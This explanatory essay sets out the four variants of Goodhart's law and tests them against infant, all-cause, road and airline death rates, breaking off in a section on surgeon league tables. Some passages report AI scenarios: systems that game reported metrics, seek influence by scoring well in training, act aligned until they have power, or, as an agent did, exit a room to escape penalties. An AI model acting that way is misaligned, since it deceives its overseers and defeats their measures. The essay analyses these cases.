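# Mortality and crash rates under the four variants of Goodhart's law, and what capable AI would face

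## What are the four ways a measure can fail under pressure?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people base decisions on it. The name comes from monetary economics in the 1970s, and economists, managers and AI researchers now apply it to several related failures. In each of them, somebody has a *goal*, which is what they want, such as pupils who can read or patients who survive. They also have a *measure* (or proxy), the number they use in place of the goal when they choose, reward or judge. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly they select or produce options for their score on the measure. A school that hires, fires and plans every lesson by its test results applies much more pressure than one that glances at them once a year.

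People disagree about how far Goodhart's law applies to AI. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend, predicts that machine learning will let people try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. This is a powerful way to reach goals that can be measured quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error gives no quick answer about whether someone has helped Bob work out how he should vote. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and reducing actual crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live good lives. As machine learning improves, he expects the reported figures to improve more than the things they are meant to measure. He expects police forces to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually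 by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. He thinks people can delay this by noticing problems and improving the proxies, until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI already meets the conditions for such a failure, because developers neither capture their full intent in the training objective nor reliably get that objective into the trained model.

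If pursuing a measure hard always separated it from the real goal, this should have happened with death rates and crash rates. Governments, hospitals and car makers have tried to lower them for decades, often with money and careers at stake, and lower rates have still generally meant that fewer people die.

*trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, a post on the newsletter Back of Mind, makes a similar objection. It argues that Goodhart's law applies only to intermediate measures. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce the number of smallpox cases, that number does not become a bad measure of smallpox cases. A death rate is also based on an *outcome count*, a tally of the events people care about rather than of something that merely correlates with them. One reader replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only the cases that doctors detect and report, and that an official can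 lower those by testing less or by frightening the people who report. The reply seems right, but it doesn't fully refute the argument. An outcome count is much closer to its goal than a test score is, and perhaps that closeness protects it from some failures and leaves it open to others. Finding out which requires examining the variants of Goodhart's law separately.

### From one law to four

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, coined the law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had tried to guide policy with monetary targets, but the statistical relationships behind those targets had broken down. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), he grants that the period's oil shock, inflation, and property boom and bust would have weakened such relationships anyway. But he noticed that the breakdowns looked worst in the relationships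 that the authorities had chosen as targets. So he remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and named his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) as the best place to find it in print.

The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and the Back of Mind post credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is a stronger claim than the original, and the post points out that Goodhart can hardly have believed it, because he advised on New Zealand's 1989 law that began modern inflation targeting.

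The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a related claim, arguably before Goodhart. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thus gives a cause for the collapse, which Goodhart's sentence leaves unexplained. He also identifies a second harm, since the pressure can spoil the schooling or policing being measured as well as the number.

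Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that at least four different mechanisms break a proxy when someone optimizes for it. He called them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divided the four into subtypes and gave most of them a small model. In these models, a *regulator* sets and uses the measure. The regulator cannot see the goal G directly, only the measure M, so it picks a threshold and admits whatever scores above it. This selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants. Causal failure requires the regulator to intervene in the system. Adversarial failure requires a second party, the *agent*, whom the regulator judges by the measure or who knows about the measure when acting.

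Garrabrant's running example is basketball. Tall people tend to play it better, so a coach who wants good players might choose them by height.

### Regressional failure

The simplest model has the measure equal to the goal plus noise:

M = G + noise

Selecting the highest values of M selects for high values of G and also for high values of the noise. A basketball coach who picks the tallest applicants gets some real ability, but also some height that doesn't improve anyone's play. In Garrabrant's example, the best player was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse. The winner's curse is another example, since the bidder who wins an auction has often overestimated the value of the prize.

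Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, state how large the shortfall is. Suppose that goal and noise both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, that they are independent, and that the noise averages zero. Then

expected goal = mean + (score − mean) × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

where Var, the variance, is the usual statistical measure of spread. The formula follows from a standard fact about normal variables: the best prediction of one from another is a straight line whose slope equals their covariance (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the predictor. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance of score and goal, which is therefore just Var(goal), while the variance of the score is Var(goal) plus Var(noise).

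With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score 3 above the mean predicts a goal value only 1.5 above the mean. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the same score predicts 2.4. If the noise has three times the goal's variance, the fraction falls to 0.25 and the prediction to 0.75. Gao and colleagues interpret the fraction as the share of optimization that goes into the goal, with the rest going into selecting noise.

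However large the noise, the fraction stays above zero, so a higher score always predicts a higher value of the goal. A coach who knows only the applicants' heights should still take the tallest, but should expect less than the height suggests. For this reason Garrabrant calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four, though also the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever the measure and the goal are not identical. A regulator can shrink the effect with a better measure. A second measure with independent errors also helps, by giving an unbiased estimate of what the first one selected.

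Whether a higher measurement still predicts a better result depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose a careless clerk occasionally writes 9'0" for 6'0". A coach who picks the tallest entry on the list will then get an ordinary six-footer. On that list, ability rises with recorded height up to about seven feet and then drops, although nobody has cheated. Gao and colleagues' proof covers normally distributed noise and, approximately, noise within narrow bounds, but not rare, enormous errors.

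### Extremal failure

In the extremal variant, pressure moves the choice into conditions where the old link between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, a coach who had learned from ordinary men that taller players are better, and then searched the whole world for the tallest, would have found Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m). Wadlow's height was due to a pituitary disorder, and he wore leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

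Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for this to happen. In the first, *model insufficiency*, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned too simple a version of it. Suppose a player's value is 2h − 0.1h², where h is his height in inches above six feet. A coach who has only measured men between 6'0" and 6'3" will see something close to a straight line, because the squared term subtracts less than one point over that range. At 6'10" the line 2h predicts 20, but the player's value is 10, the highest possible at any height. At 7'8" his value is zero, and at Wadlow's height the formula gives −52.5 where the line gives 70.

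The second way is a *change of regime*, where the relationship between the measure and the goal is different beyond some boundary. In the formal model, the goal equals M + x when M is at or below a value a, and M + y when M is above it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument for wind speed, which may read systematically low beyond the speeds it was designed for, so that a given reading goes with more damage than the relationship at lower speeds would predict. Wadlow is probably a better example of this than of the curve above, since a different biological process produced his height.

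Garrabrant also gives a purely mathematical example. The measure and the goal are correlated and normally distributed, both averaging zero. The measure is plotted on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical one, and only points inside a large circle around the centre are possible. If one samples a handful of points and keeps the one with the highest measure, its goal value will usually be high too. Taking more samples improves both at first, but with enough samples the selected point lies near the rightmost point of the circle, where the measure has its largest possible value and the goal has fallen back to zero. The correlation across the whole population is unchanged, but at very high pressure the boundary replaces it in determining which point is selected. Without the circle, only the regressional shortfall remains.

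Extremal failure, unlike regressional failure, depends on how far a measure is pushed. A regulator may avoid it by stopping at scores that are high but still familiar, which is the remedy Garrabrant recommends. A measure can therefore look sound for decades only because nobody had the means to push it far enough.

### Causal failure

So far the coach has only chosen among people as they are. Causal failure occurs when someone tries to raise the score by changing the system, and the change affects the measure without affecting the goal as expected.

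Garrabrant's example swaps the roles of measure and goal. A boy who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, so he starts practicing. His skill improves, but he doesn't get any taller, because the real correlation he saw comes from height improving skill. Garrabrant finds the naive form of this mistake rare and says most of his examples sound obnoxious, like eating caviar to become rich.

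Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator may intervene. The boy's case can illustrate the *intermediary*, a link in the chain from goal to measure. Tall children get more time on court, which builds their skill. Buying practice hours doesn't make anyone taller, and once everyone can buy them, skill no longer indicates height.

In a *shared cause* intervention, the regulator acts on something that drives both the measure and the goal. If good food in childhood makes people both taller and more athletic, a school that feeds all its pupils equally well will raise both height and ability. But differences in height among those pupils will no longer reflect differences in diet, so height will be a poorer guide to who plays well, and further selection by height will gain less than it used to. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher who drills test-taking skills may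 raise scores on two different tests while lowering the correlation between them. This subtype damages the measure without necessarily harming the goal, so an assessment of any real measure has to consider the two effects separately.

The crudest of the three is *metric manipulation*, in which the regulator sets the measure directly, like a coach who adds two inches to every player's height in the match programme.

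A causal failure can happen even when the regulator understands how the world works. Someone who understands wind perfectly but builds many windmills in one place will still change the wind there, and so change the relationship the plan relied on. A mistake about causes also doesn't by itself make a failure causal. If the coach believes that height produces ability when a third factor produces both, but he still only chooses players, Manheim and Garrabrant count the result as a worse case of regressional or extremal failure.

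### Adversarial failure

Garrabrant observes that aspiring professionals might just lie about their height. This failure involves a second party who knows about the measure and wants something different from what the regulator wants. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary on the institute's website, describes a regulator that optimizes U as a proxy for the true goal V. An agent with a different goal W draws on the same limited resources, so the two goals conflict. Once the agent knows about U, it has reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, which stops them from coinciding with high values of V.

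Manheim and Garrabrant again find more than one case here. In *adversarial misalignment*, the regulator offers the agent nothing, but the agent has its own goals and sees how the regulator's choice can serve them. Suppose a manager earns a fee whenever one of his clients gets a contract, and he knows that the coach selects players by recorded height. He sends the clients whose recorded height most exceeds their true height to the trials, and the coach takes them. The manager hasn't changed anyone's height or falsified any records. He has used ordinary measurement errors to his advantage by choosing which clients to send.

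The formal model works the same way. The regulator's measure is G_R + X, the regulator's goal plus an error, and the agent selects on G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by the same error. When X averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all possibilities. But the regulator admits only high scores, and among these X tends to be positive. The product is then positively correlated with the agent's goal, so even weak selection by the agent redirects the regulator's much stronger selection toward that goal.

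The other case is the *cobra effect*, where the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money, leaving the country with more cobras than before. In the model, the reward gives the agent a reason to raise the regulator's measure, on top of whatever goals it already had. The agent then looks for something that affects the measure but that the regulator had ignored, such as the number of cobras bred at home, perhaps because it had never varied before. Players who stuff their shoes because the club pays by the inch do the same. The reward can also cause a failure without any tampering, as when a recruiter paid by the inch searches harder than the club would have and recruits Wadlow.

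The recruiter's case shows that the adversarial variant differs somewhat in kind from the other three, because agents do their damage through those three. The same act can also be classified differently depending on the role of the person who does it. A teacher who changes grades causes a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, but an adversarial one if someone else uses those grades to judge the teacher. Later writers have classified the variants differently. Gao and colleagues, for instance, treat causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure.

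The police forces in Christiano's scenario, which hide their failures and suppress complaints, are mostly a case of the cobra effect, with machine learning used to find new tricks. The second part of his forecast concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because a good score helps them gain influence. This is adversarial misalignment, of the kind the manager practises on the coach. Garrabrant gives a similar example of an AI system that does what people want until it has the power to do otherwise, and so scores perfectly up to that point. Christiano sees no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

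### Telling the variants apart

If well-behaved noise is the only problem, people with higher scores still do better on the goal, but by less than their scores predict. If the goal stops rising with the score, or falls as the score rises, there must be another cause, either another variant or an error like the clerk's. Gao and colleagues made this argument about reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences so that their scores can be used to train another model.

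Garrabrant's test for causal failure is to observe cases without intervening. Seven-footers whom a coach finds in the street play basketball better than the average passer-by, but people he has put in platform shoes don't. The failure is causal if the link between measure and goal holds among cases that scored high without intervention but breaks among cases that someone pushed to a high score.

Extremal failure can be recognized because it starts at or beyond the edge of earlier experience and recedes when the regulator backs off to more ordinary scores. Adversarial failure requires a second agent who knows or guesses the measure, has a different goal, and can influence either the score or the choice of what gets scored. If any of these conditions is missing, the failure is not adversarial. Garrabrant suggests that a regulator may avoid the problem by keeping the measure secret, at least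 from adversaries of ordinary intelligence. If a measure worked while it was secret and failed once it was published, that would therefore point to gaming.

The variants can be hard to tell apart in practice because they often occur together. An adversary may find it easier to tamper with a few extreme cases than with the whole population, so a relationship that seems to break down naturally at the extremes may have been manipulated. The philosophy paper *against proxy* notes that proxies allow decisions where true values are too complicated to measure, and asks under what conditions maximizing them turns out badly. Answering that for a particular measure requires some view of the goal apart from the measure itself. The coach can watch his players play, but someone checking a death rate has to find a second source of information about who died.

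## Which death and crash measures succeeded, and how can one tell what they escaped?

The infant death rate, the all-cause death rate, US road deaths per mile and fatal airline accidents per flight have all fallen. Each rate divides a count of deaths or accidents by a count of the people, miles or flights at risk, and either count can be wrong. Who does the counting and who wanted a lower number both matter in judging whether a fall is real, but independent evidence of the fall matters most.

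### Infant and all-cause death rates

The infant death rate is the number of children who die before their first birthday for every 1,000 live births. In the United States, it fell from 99.9 in 1915 to 5.6 in 2023, according to USAFacts' *What is the US infant mortality rate?* Most of the fall came by 1950, when the rate was 29.2, according to *Health, United States, 2019* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *Health, United States, 2016* gives 16.07 for 1975. CDC reports a rate of 5.52 for 2024, from 20,048 deaths. March of Dimes' *Transformational Change Takes Time, Dedication* puts the provisional rate for 2025 at 5.36, a statistically significant fall.

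These figures come from civil registration, which legally requires a certificate for every birth and death. States send these records to the CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which links each infant's death certificate to the birth certificate. About a third of infant death records arrive with the cause undetermined or still under investigation, so NCHS delays its estimates by three months (CDC, *Quarterly Provisional Estimates of Infant Mortality, 2023-Quarter 4, 2025*).

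NCHS also checks for missing records by dividing the number it has received from a state for a given month by the state's separate count of infant deaths that month. CDC statisticians then weight the records by the inverse of that fraction. If 95 records have arrived and the state counted 100 deaths, each record counts as about 1.05 deaths. Because the records and the counts both come from state registration offices, the check can find certificates lost on the way to NCHS, but not deaths that nobody registered.

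The size of the fall in infant mortality is better evidence. The 2024 figures imply about 3.63 million births, and at the 1915 rate about 363,000 of those infants would have died instead of 20,048. Nobody could conceal about 340,000 deaths a year, because those children would have birth certificates but no later clinic or school records.

The ages at death also help show whether the fall was real. A hospital could in principle lower its neonatal death rate (deaths in the first 28 days) by recording a baby who died within minutes as a stillbirth, but it couldn't do that with a six-month-old. Yet between 1950 and 2024 the death rate from 28 days to one year fell by 79%, from 8.7 to about 1.9, almost as much as the neonatal rate, which fell by 82%.

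Statisticians adjust the all-cause death rate for age, because an ageing country has more deaths even when nobody's risk has risen. The adjusted rate is what the death rate would be if the population had a fixed, standard mix of ages. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) puts it at 689.2 per 100,000 for 2025. That is 4.6% below 2024 and the lowest on record, although the number of deaths rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.09 million. CNN's Deidre McPhillips reported that the record covers more than a century and that the rate has fallen by 22% since the pandemic year of 2021.

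Life expectancy reached 79 years in 2024, also a record, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Statisticians calculate life expectancy from the same death rates, so it isn't independent confirmation.

In this measure, the count of people is less reliable than the count of deaths. Between 2024 and 2025, the recorded death rate of Americans of more than one race fell by 44%, from 333.9 to 187.3, even though their deaths rose from 16,782 to 17,082. The Census Bureau had changed its method of estimating the population, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that such changes can distort rates, particularly for small groups.

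The figures for the oldest Americans may contain a milder case of the same problem. Dividing deaths by death rates gives about 6.44 million people aged 85 and over in 2024 and 7.04 million in 2025. Ageing alone can hardly explain a 9% rise in a year, so the new method probably accounts for part of the fall in that group's death rate, and so for part of the national record.

It doesn't account for all of the fall. Deaths below the age of 65 fell from about 731,000 to 701,000, and deaths between 25 and 34 fell by more than a tenth. A few late certificates for accidental deaths will narrow the gap, but revising the population figures can't reduce the number of death certificates. Over longer periods, pension schemes also provide evidence from outside the health system. They keep their own records of deaths because they stop paying when a member dies, and they have had to pay people for longer.

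Pressure to lower these national rates is widespread but not very strong. USAFacts notes that officials treat infant mortality as a marker of a society's health, and comparisons between states must embarrass some of them. In 2024, Mississippi had 9.65 infant deaths per 1,000 births and New Hampshire just under 3 (Fortune, 2026). But it is hard to imagine anyone losing a job because the national death rate rose by 1%. A hospital or surgeon whose own death rate is published has much more at stake, so the national rate's success as a measure does not show that theirs succeed too.

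### Road deaths per mile

Road safety is usually measured by deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. In the United States, this rate was above 5 in the mid-1960s. By 2025 it had fallen to 1.10, the second-lowest since NHTSA's record began in 1975, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The rate was already down to 1.08 in 2014, so there has been no net progress for a decade. It rose after 2014, most sharply during the pandemic, and then fell. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.99, down from 1.05 a year earlier.

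NHTSA takes its death counts from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a census of fatal crashes. FARS includes a crash if it involved a motor vehicle travelling on a road open to the public and someone, inside the vehicle or outside it, died within 30 days. The 30-day limit gives every state the same rule but leaves out anyone who dies later. The 2025 figure is still a projection. NHTSA calculated it from earlier years of FARS, an early-notification system and separate monthly state counts, and expects to revise it only slightly. The mileage figures come from the Federal Highway Administration.

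The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, keeps its own count of road deaths, using a somewhat broader definition than NHTSA. It estimated 18,720 deaths for the first half of 2025, a fall of 13% (Claims Journal, *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025*, 2025), while NHTSA estimated 17,140, a fall of 8.2%. For the first half of 2026, the council estimates 18,460 deaths, 2% fewer than its revised count for the same months of 2025 (National Safety Council, *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*), and a death rate of 1.12 (Carrier Management, 2026).

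This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* acknowledges that the state officials who report to the council are often the same people who supply data to FARS. An official who left deaths out of one tally could therefore leave them out of both.

Death certificates are a better check, because doctors and coroners fill them in. At 2025 mileage, a rate of 5 deaths per 100 million miles would have meant about 167,000 road deaths, 130,000 more than NHTSA estimates. Ahmad and colleagues count 184,265 deaths from all unintentional injuries that year, including falls, poisonings and road crashes. If the long decline in the road death rate were an illusion, nearly nine in ten of the accidental deaths that certificates attribute to other causes would have to be misclassified road deaths.

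Carmakers, state governments and federal officials all wanted a lower figure for traffic deaths, and the federal officials also wanted credit for it. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) that deaths had fallen to "record lows". But the same announcement calls the rate the second-lowest, and a table from NHTSA, an agency within the department, shows fewer deaths in 2014, 2015 and 2019. Only the wording was exaggerated, and anyone could check it against the published counts.

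### Fatal accidents per flight

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal (IATA, 2026). Its director general, Willie Walsh, says in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* that there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. He adds that the industry's goal is zero.

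A rate this low is hard to judge from a single year. There were seven fatal accidents in 2024 and eight in 2025. Five-year periods are more informative. IATA's average of six fatal accidents a year comes to about 30 for 2021–2025, and the same number of flights at the older rate would have had about 48.

A trade body has an interest in these figures, but an airline can hardly hide a crash that kills its passengers. Relatives, insurers, air traffic controllers and the manufacturer all learn of it, and international rules require the country where it happened to open an investigation. Fatal accidents are the more reliable measure because non-fatal ones leave more room for judgement about what counts. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reported IATA's complaint that investigators' delays hinder future safety improvements. The crash itself is still known while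 the report on its cause is pending.

The pressure on airlines also differs from that on a school with poor test results. An airline that has a crash loses an aircraft, its customers' trust and perhaps its licence, even if nobody publishes crash rates. Much of its effort therefore goes into preventing crashes rather than improving the statistic.

### Outcome counts and surrogates

Each of these numbers is an outcome count, or close to one. A *surrogate* is a correlate used in place of an outcome. A doctor who judges a drug by patients' cholesterol rather than their survival is using a surrogate. The drug can improve cholesterol without preventing any deaths, because it may not act through the causes that connect the two. A death register records the outcome directly. Clerks can lose entries, and officials can define deaths badly or lie about them, but they can't lower an honest count unless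 somebody lives longer.

The same number can be an outcome count for one goal and a surrogate for another. The infant death rate is an outcome count if the goal is infant survival, but it is a surrogate when officials use it as a marker of a whole society's health. A government could lower it by building excellent neonatal wards without making adults any healthier.

Even a perfect count of deaths measures only part of what people want from medicine or road safety. It leaves out patients who survive in constant pain and drivers paralysed in crashes. National averages also hide differences between groups. Fortune reported that infants born to Black women died in 2024 at more than twice the rate of infants born to Hispanic, white or Asian American women. The national rate is therefore little help in judging whether every child has an equal chance.

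The choice of denominator also changes the goal. The road death rate was almost the same in 2014 and 2025, at 1.08 and 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. But Americans drove more in 2025, and 3,896 more people died, an increase of 12%. The two years were about equally good if the goal is to make a given journey safe, but 2025 was clearly worse if the goal is to have fewer people die on the roads.

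Similarly, the rate of all airline accidents fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights in 2025, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Each accident counts once in the rate, whether it kills nobody or 241 people. The figure for deaths on board also omits some deaths. Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026) gives 429 in all, including 19 people who were not on board the Air India jet that crashed in June.

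To judge any of these measures, we therefore have to say what its goal is. For the two death rates, the natural goal is survival, to the first birthday or at any age. For the road rate, it is driving a mile without anyone being killed, and for the airline rate, it is completing a flight without a fatal accident. A measure may succeed by these narrow goals and still be a poor guide to health, welfare or fairness.

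### Held, repaired, damaged or untested

Once the goal is clear, a measure can receive one of four verdicts for each variant of Goodhart's law. It *held* if it came under that kind of pressure and kept tracking the goal. It was *repaired* if it failed and someone fixed it, as when a coach discovers that players have stuffed their shoes and starts measuring them barefoot. It was *damaged* if it failed and stayed distorted. It is *untested* if nobody has put that kind of pressure on it.

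A death rate that stayed accurate while powerful people tried to corrupt it is evidence against the fear that pressure ruins measures. If nobody tried to corrupt it, its accuracy is no evidence either way, and we can't count it as a success. Suppose a coach has always measured his players' heights in secret and has never caught one cheating. He can't conclude that players don't stuff their shoes, because none of them had a reason to, and he can't use his record to predict what they will do next season, when the club announces that it pays by the inch.

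Each variant needs a different test:

- **Regressional:** somebody must have picked out the best scorers from among many, as a ministry does when it rewards the hospitals with the fewest deaths. Merely following one national rate over time involves no such choice.
- **Extremal:** the measure must have gone beyond the range in which people learned to trust it.
- **Causal:** somebody must have tried to change the score by intervening, which governments and carmakers have done constantly.
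- **Adversarial:** somebody with a different goal must have known about the measure and been able to influence it.

A measure that held against a ministry's modest efforts may still fail under stronger pressure. Judging that a measure held also requires evidence from outside it, since a successfully falsified death rate would look just like a real improvement. The four national or worldwide rates have such evidence for their long-run falls. Hiding most of the deaths was impossible, but the evidence is too coarse to rule out small distortions, such as hiding 2% of them.

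### Can people agree on the variants?

Judging each variant separately is useful only if people can tell which variant a case belongs to. Nobody seems to have published a classification of death and crash rates by variant, and people who have tried to apply the four categories elsewhere have had difficulty.

One critic on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, argued that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average, a coach who picks the tallest will miss some better players, but height remains the same imperfect guide it was before he started. Widening the law to include every goal that people miss because their proxy is imperfect would make it cover almost everything. The critic preferred to count only the losses that go beyond what an imperfect correlation would lead anyone to expect.

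Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede the point, admitting that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. The simplest regressional case hardly fits that definition, because with normally distributed noise the same straight line predicts the goal from the score however high the score goes. The dispute looks partly verbal, since *All I know is Goodhart* notes that people commonly use "Goodhart's law" for two different claims. Regressional failure easily fits the simpler one, that maximizing a proxy differs from maximizing the real objective.

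The critic seems right about the name, but the mistake is real. A ministry that rewards the hospitals with the lowest death rates will reward some that were just lucky, and it needs to know how many. Regressional failure should therefore be judged separately, by a milder standard than the other variants. The measure has succeeded if better scores still predict better results and people allow for results falling short of the scores.

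The critic's other complaint was that "adversarial" covers too much. Executives who inflate their company's earnings to collect a bonus are deceiving somebody. The critic also described a programmer training an AI agent to find its way around a room. The agent mostly lost points while it stayed in the room, and walking out of bounds ended the attempt with no penalty, so it learned to leave at once. Nobody lied, and the agent had no prior aim to hide. Calling both cases adversarial obscures their different remedies, which are an honest audit for the first and a better scoring rule for the second.

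Manheim replied that the adversarial category was indeed less clear than the others and needed more work. He pointed to the subdivisions in his paper with Garrabrant and to his later paper on cases with several parties. He wrote that a single agent could also suffer any of the failures seen in those cases, but that misaligned goals or poor coordination cause them when several parties are involved. A case can therefore be labelled "adversarial" for who caused the failure and also have a second label for how the link between measure and goal broke.

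*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the taxonomy to one example, agreement as a proxy for good reasoning, and sorts the ways the proxy might fail. If you look for the people who agree with you most, for instance, you may find people who merely share your training (regressional) or yes-men (adversarial). The effect of power was harder to classify. A boss gets more agreement because some subordinates pretend to agree and others honestly defer, and a well-meaning boss may even seek more power after noticing that it brings agreement. The author classified this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and still wasn't sure.

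The author also suspected that many of the causal examples could be regressional. The line between regressional and extremal cases seemed to depend only on what humans happen to find normal. For example, a friend who shares your background and an exact copy of you would both agree with you for the same bad reason, but only the friend is someone you might meet.

One reader drew that line elsewhere, arguing that a regressional measure stops working as soon as somebody optimizes for it, while an extremal one works for a while and then fails. The reader's example of a regressional measure was an empty inbox, which is a fair sign of finished work until its owner sets up a filter that deletes all incoming mail. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the filter is metric manipulation and therefore causal. Others would replace the scheme altogether. For example, Mateusz sorts the causes of such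 failures under the three headings in the title of *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*.

Much of the disagreement about power arose because the example was imaginary and didn't specify who was doing what. In historical cases, one can often find out. A failure is adversarial if anybody with a different goal influenced the score or the choice of what to score, and one can then add which of the other three routes it took. Otherwise, it is causal if it followed from people changing the system. If they only chose among the options the system offered, the failure is regressional if the scores stayed within the familiar range, and extremal if the link broke because the scores went beyond it.

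The 30-day rule can serve as a test case. Suppose that intensive care improves, so that some crash victims who would have died on day 20 die on day 40. FARS then records fewer road deaths, though these patients have gained only 20 days. If their doctors only wanted to keep them alive, the failure is causal. If a hospital prolonged their treatment to protect its own 30-day death rate, the failure is adversarial and took a causal route. When nobody can establish the motive, the case should keep both labels. The choice between them matters only if it would change the verdict, and here it wouldn't, because the count overstates survival by the same amount either way.

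Some errors belong to none of the four variants. The recorded death rate of multiracial Americans fell by 44% because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates the population, and there is no sign that anyone made the change to make the rate look better. The figure is misleading, but it isn't evidence for or against Goodhart's law. If an official had chosen the new method to make the rate look better, the change would have been manipulation, even with the same figures.

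## Did death and crash rates escape the selection of lucky results?

Death and crash rates did not escape it, because even an honest count of deaths is partly luck. If two equally good surgeons each operate on a hundred patients, one may lose one patient and the other five. Patients choosing between them want to know their own chance of survival, and the past count is only a noisy estimate of that. The measure here is the surgeon's death rate so far, and the goal is the survival of future patients.

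Chance changes a death count by a smaller percentage when there are more deaths. If each death is unlikely and independent of the others, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. For the 20,048 American infants who died in 2024, the standard deviation is about 142, or 0.7% of the total. For a surgeon who would lose nine patients on average, it is three, or 33%. Chance therefore has little effect on national totals but a much larger one on the records of single surgeons, hospitals and stretches of road, which are the ones people rank.

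### Hospitals and surgeons

Suppose 87 surgeons each operate on 250 patients, and every patient has a 3% risk of dying whoever operates. On average, a surgeon will lose 7.5 patients, but the luckiest of the 87 will typically lose about two and the unluckiest about 14, so their death rates will range from about 0.8% to 5.6%. A patient who picks the surgeon with the lowest rate still has a 3% risk of dying.

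New York State published a real table of this kind for heart bypass surgery after the newspaper Newsday used freedom of information law to obtain named surgeons' death rates. *League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) examined the first 17 of the 87 surgeons named for 1990–1992. To try to make the comparison fair, the state estimated each patient's risk from known risk factors and added up the risks to get each surgeon's expected number of deaths. It then multiplied the ratio of actual to expected deaths by the state average death rate of 2.99%.

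The adjusted rates ran from 1.04% to 5.45%, but each surgeon had only 5 to 33 deaths. Just three of the 17 differed from the state average by more than chance could easily explain. They included a surgeon with a rate of 5.14%, who had 33 deaths in 636 operations, but not the surgeon with the highest rate, which came from only 13 deaths in 222 operations.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter then treated the surgeons as members of one population whose true death rates vary around an average. This pulls each surgeon's estimate toward the average, most strongly for surgeons with few cases, by the same logic as the formula for normally distributed noise. After this correction, called *shrinkage*, only one surgeon clearly differed from the state average.

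Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate, but the ranking remains unreliable. Only five of the 17 surgeons could be confidently placed in one half of the list before the correction, and only two after it. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also cite a review in which 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other within a year. If the ranking had been random, about 50% would have moved. The reviewers blamed poor risk adjustment, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter answered that such movement is inevitable when ranking people who perform about equally well.

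Hospital units have the same problem. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine British units for six years and found that their ranks fluctuated substantially, with wide and overlapping margins of error. It concluded that such annual tables cannot reliably compare hospitals or identify good practice.

How many patients would be enough? Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004) calculated the minimum caseload at which a hospital's death rate could reveal poor care, for seven operations that people had proposed as indicators of quality. For bypass surgery it was 219, and 90% of the hospitals performing the operation reached it. For the other six operations, most hospitals fell short:

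| Operation | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|
| Heart bypass | 90% |
| Craniotomy (opening the skull) | 33% |
| Heart surgery on children | 25% |
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 8% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 2% |
| Removal of part of the oesophagus | 1% |
| Hip replacement | under 1% |

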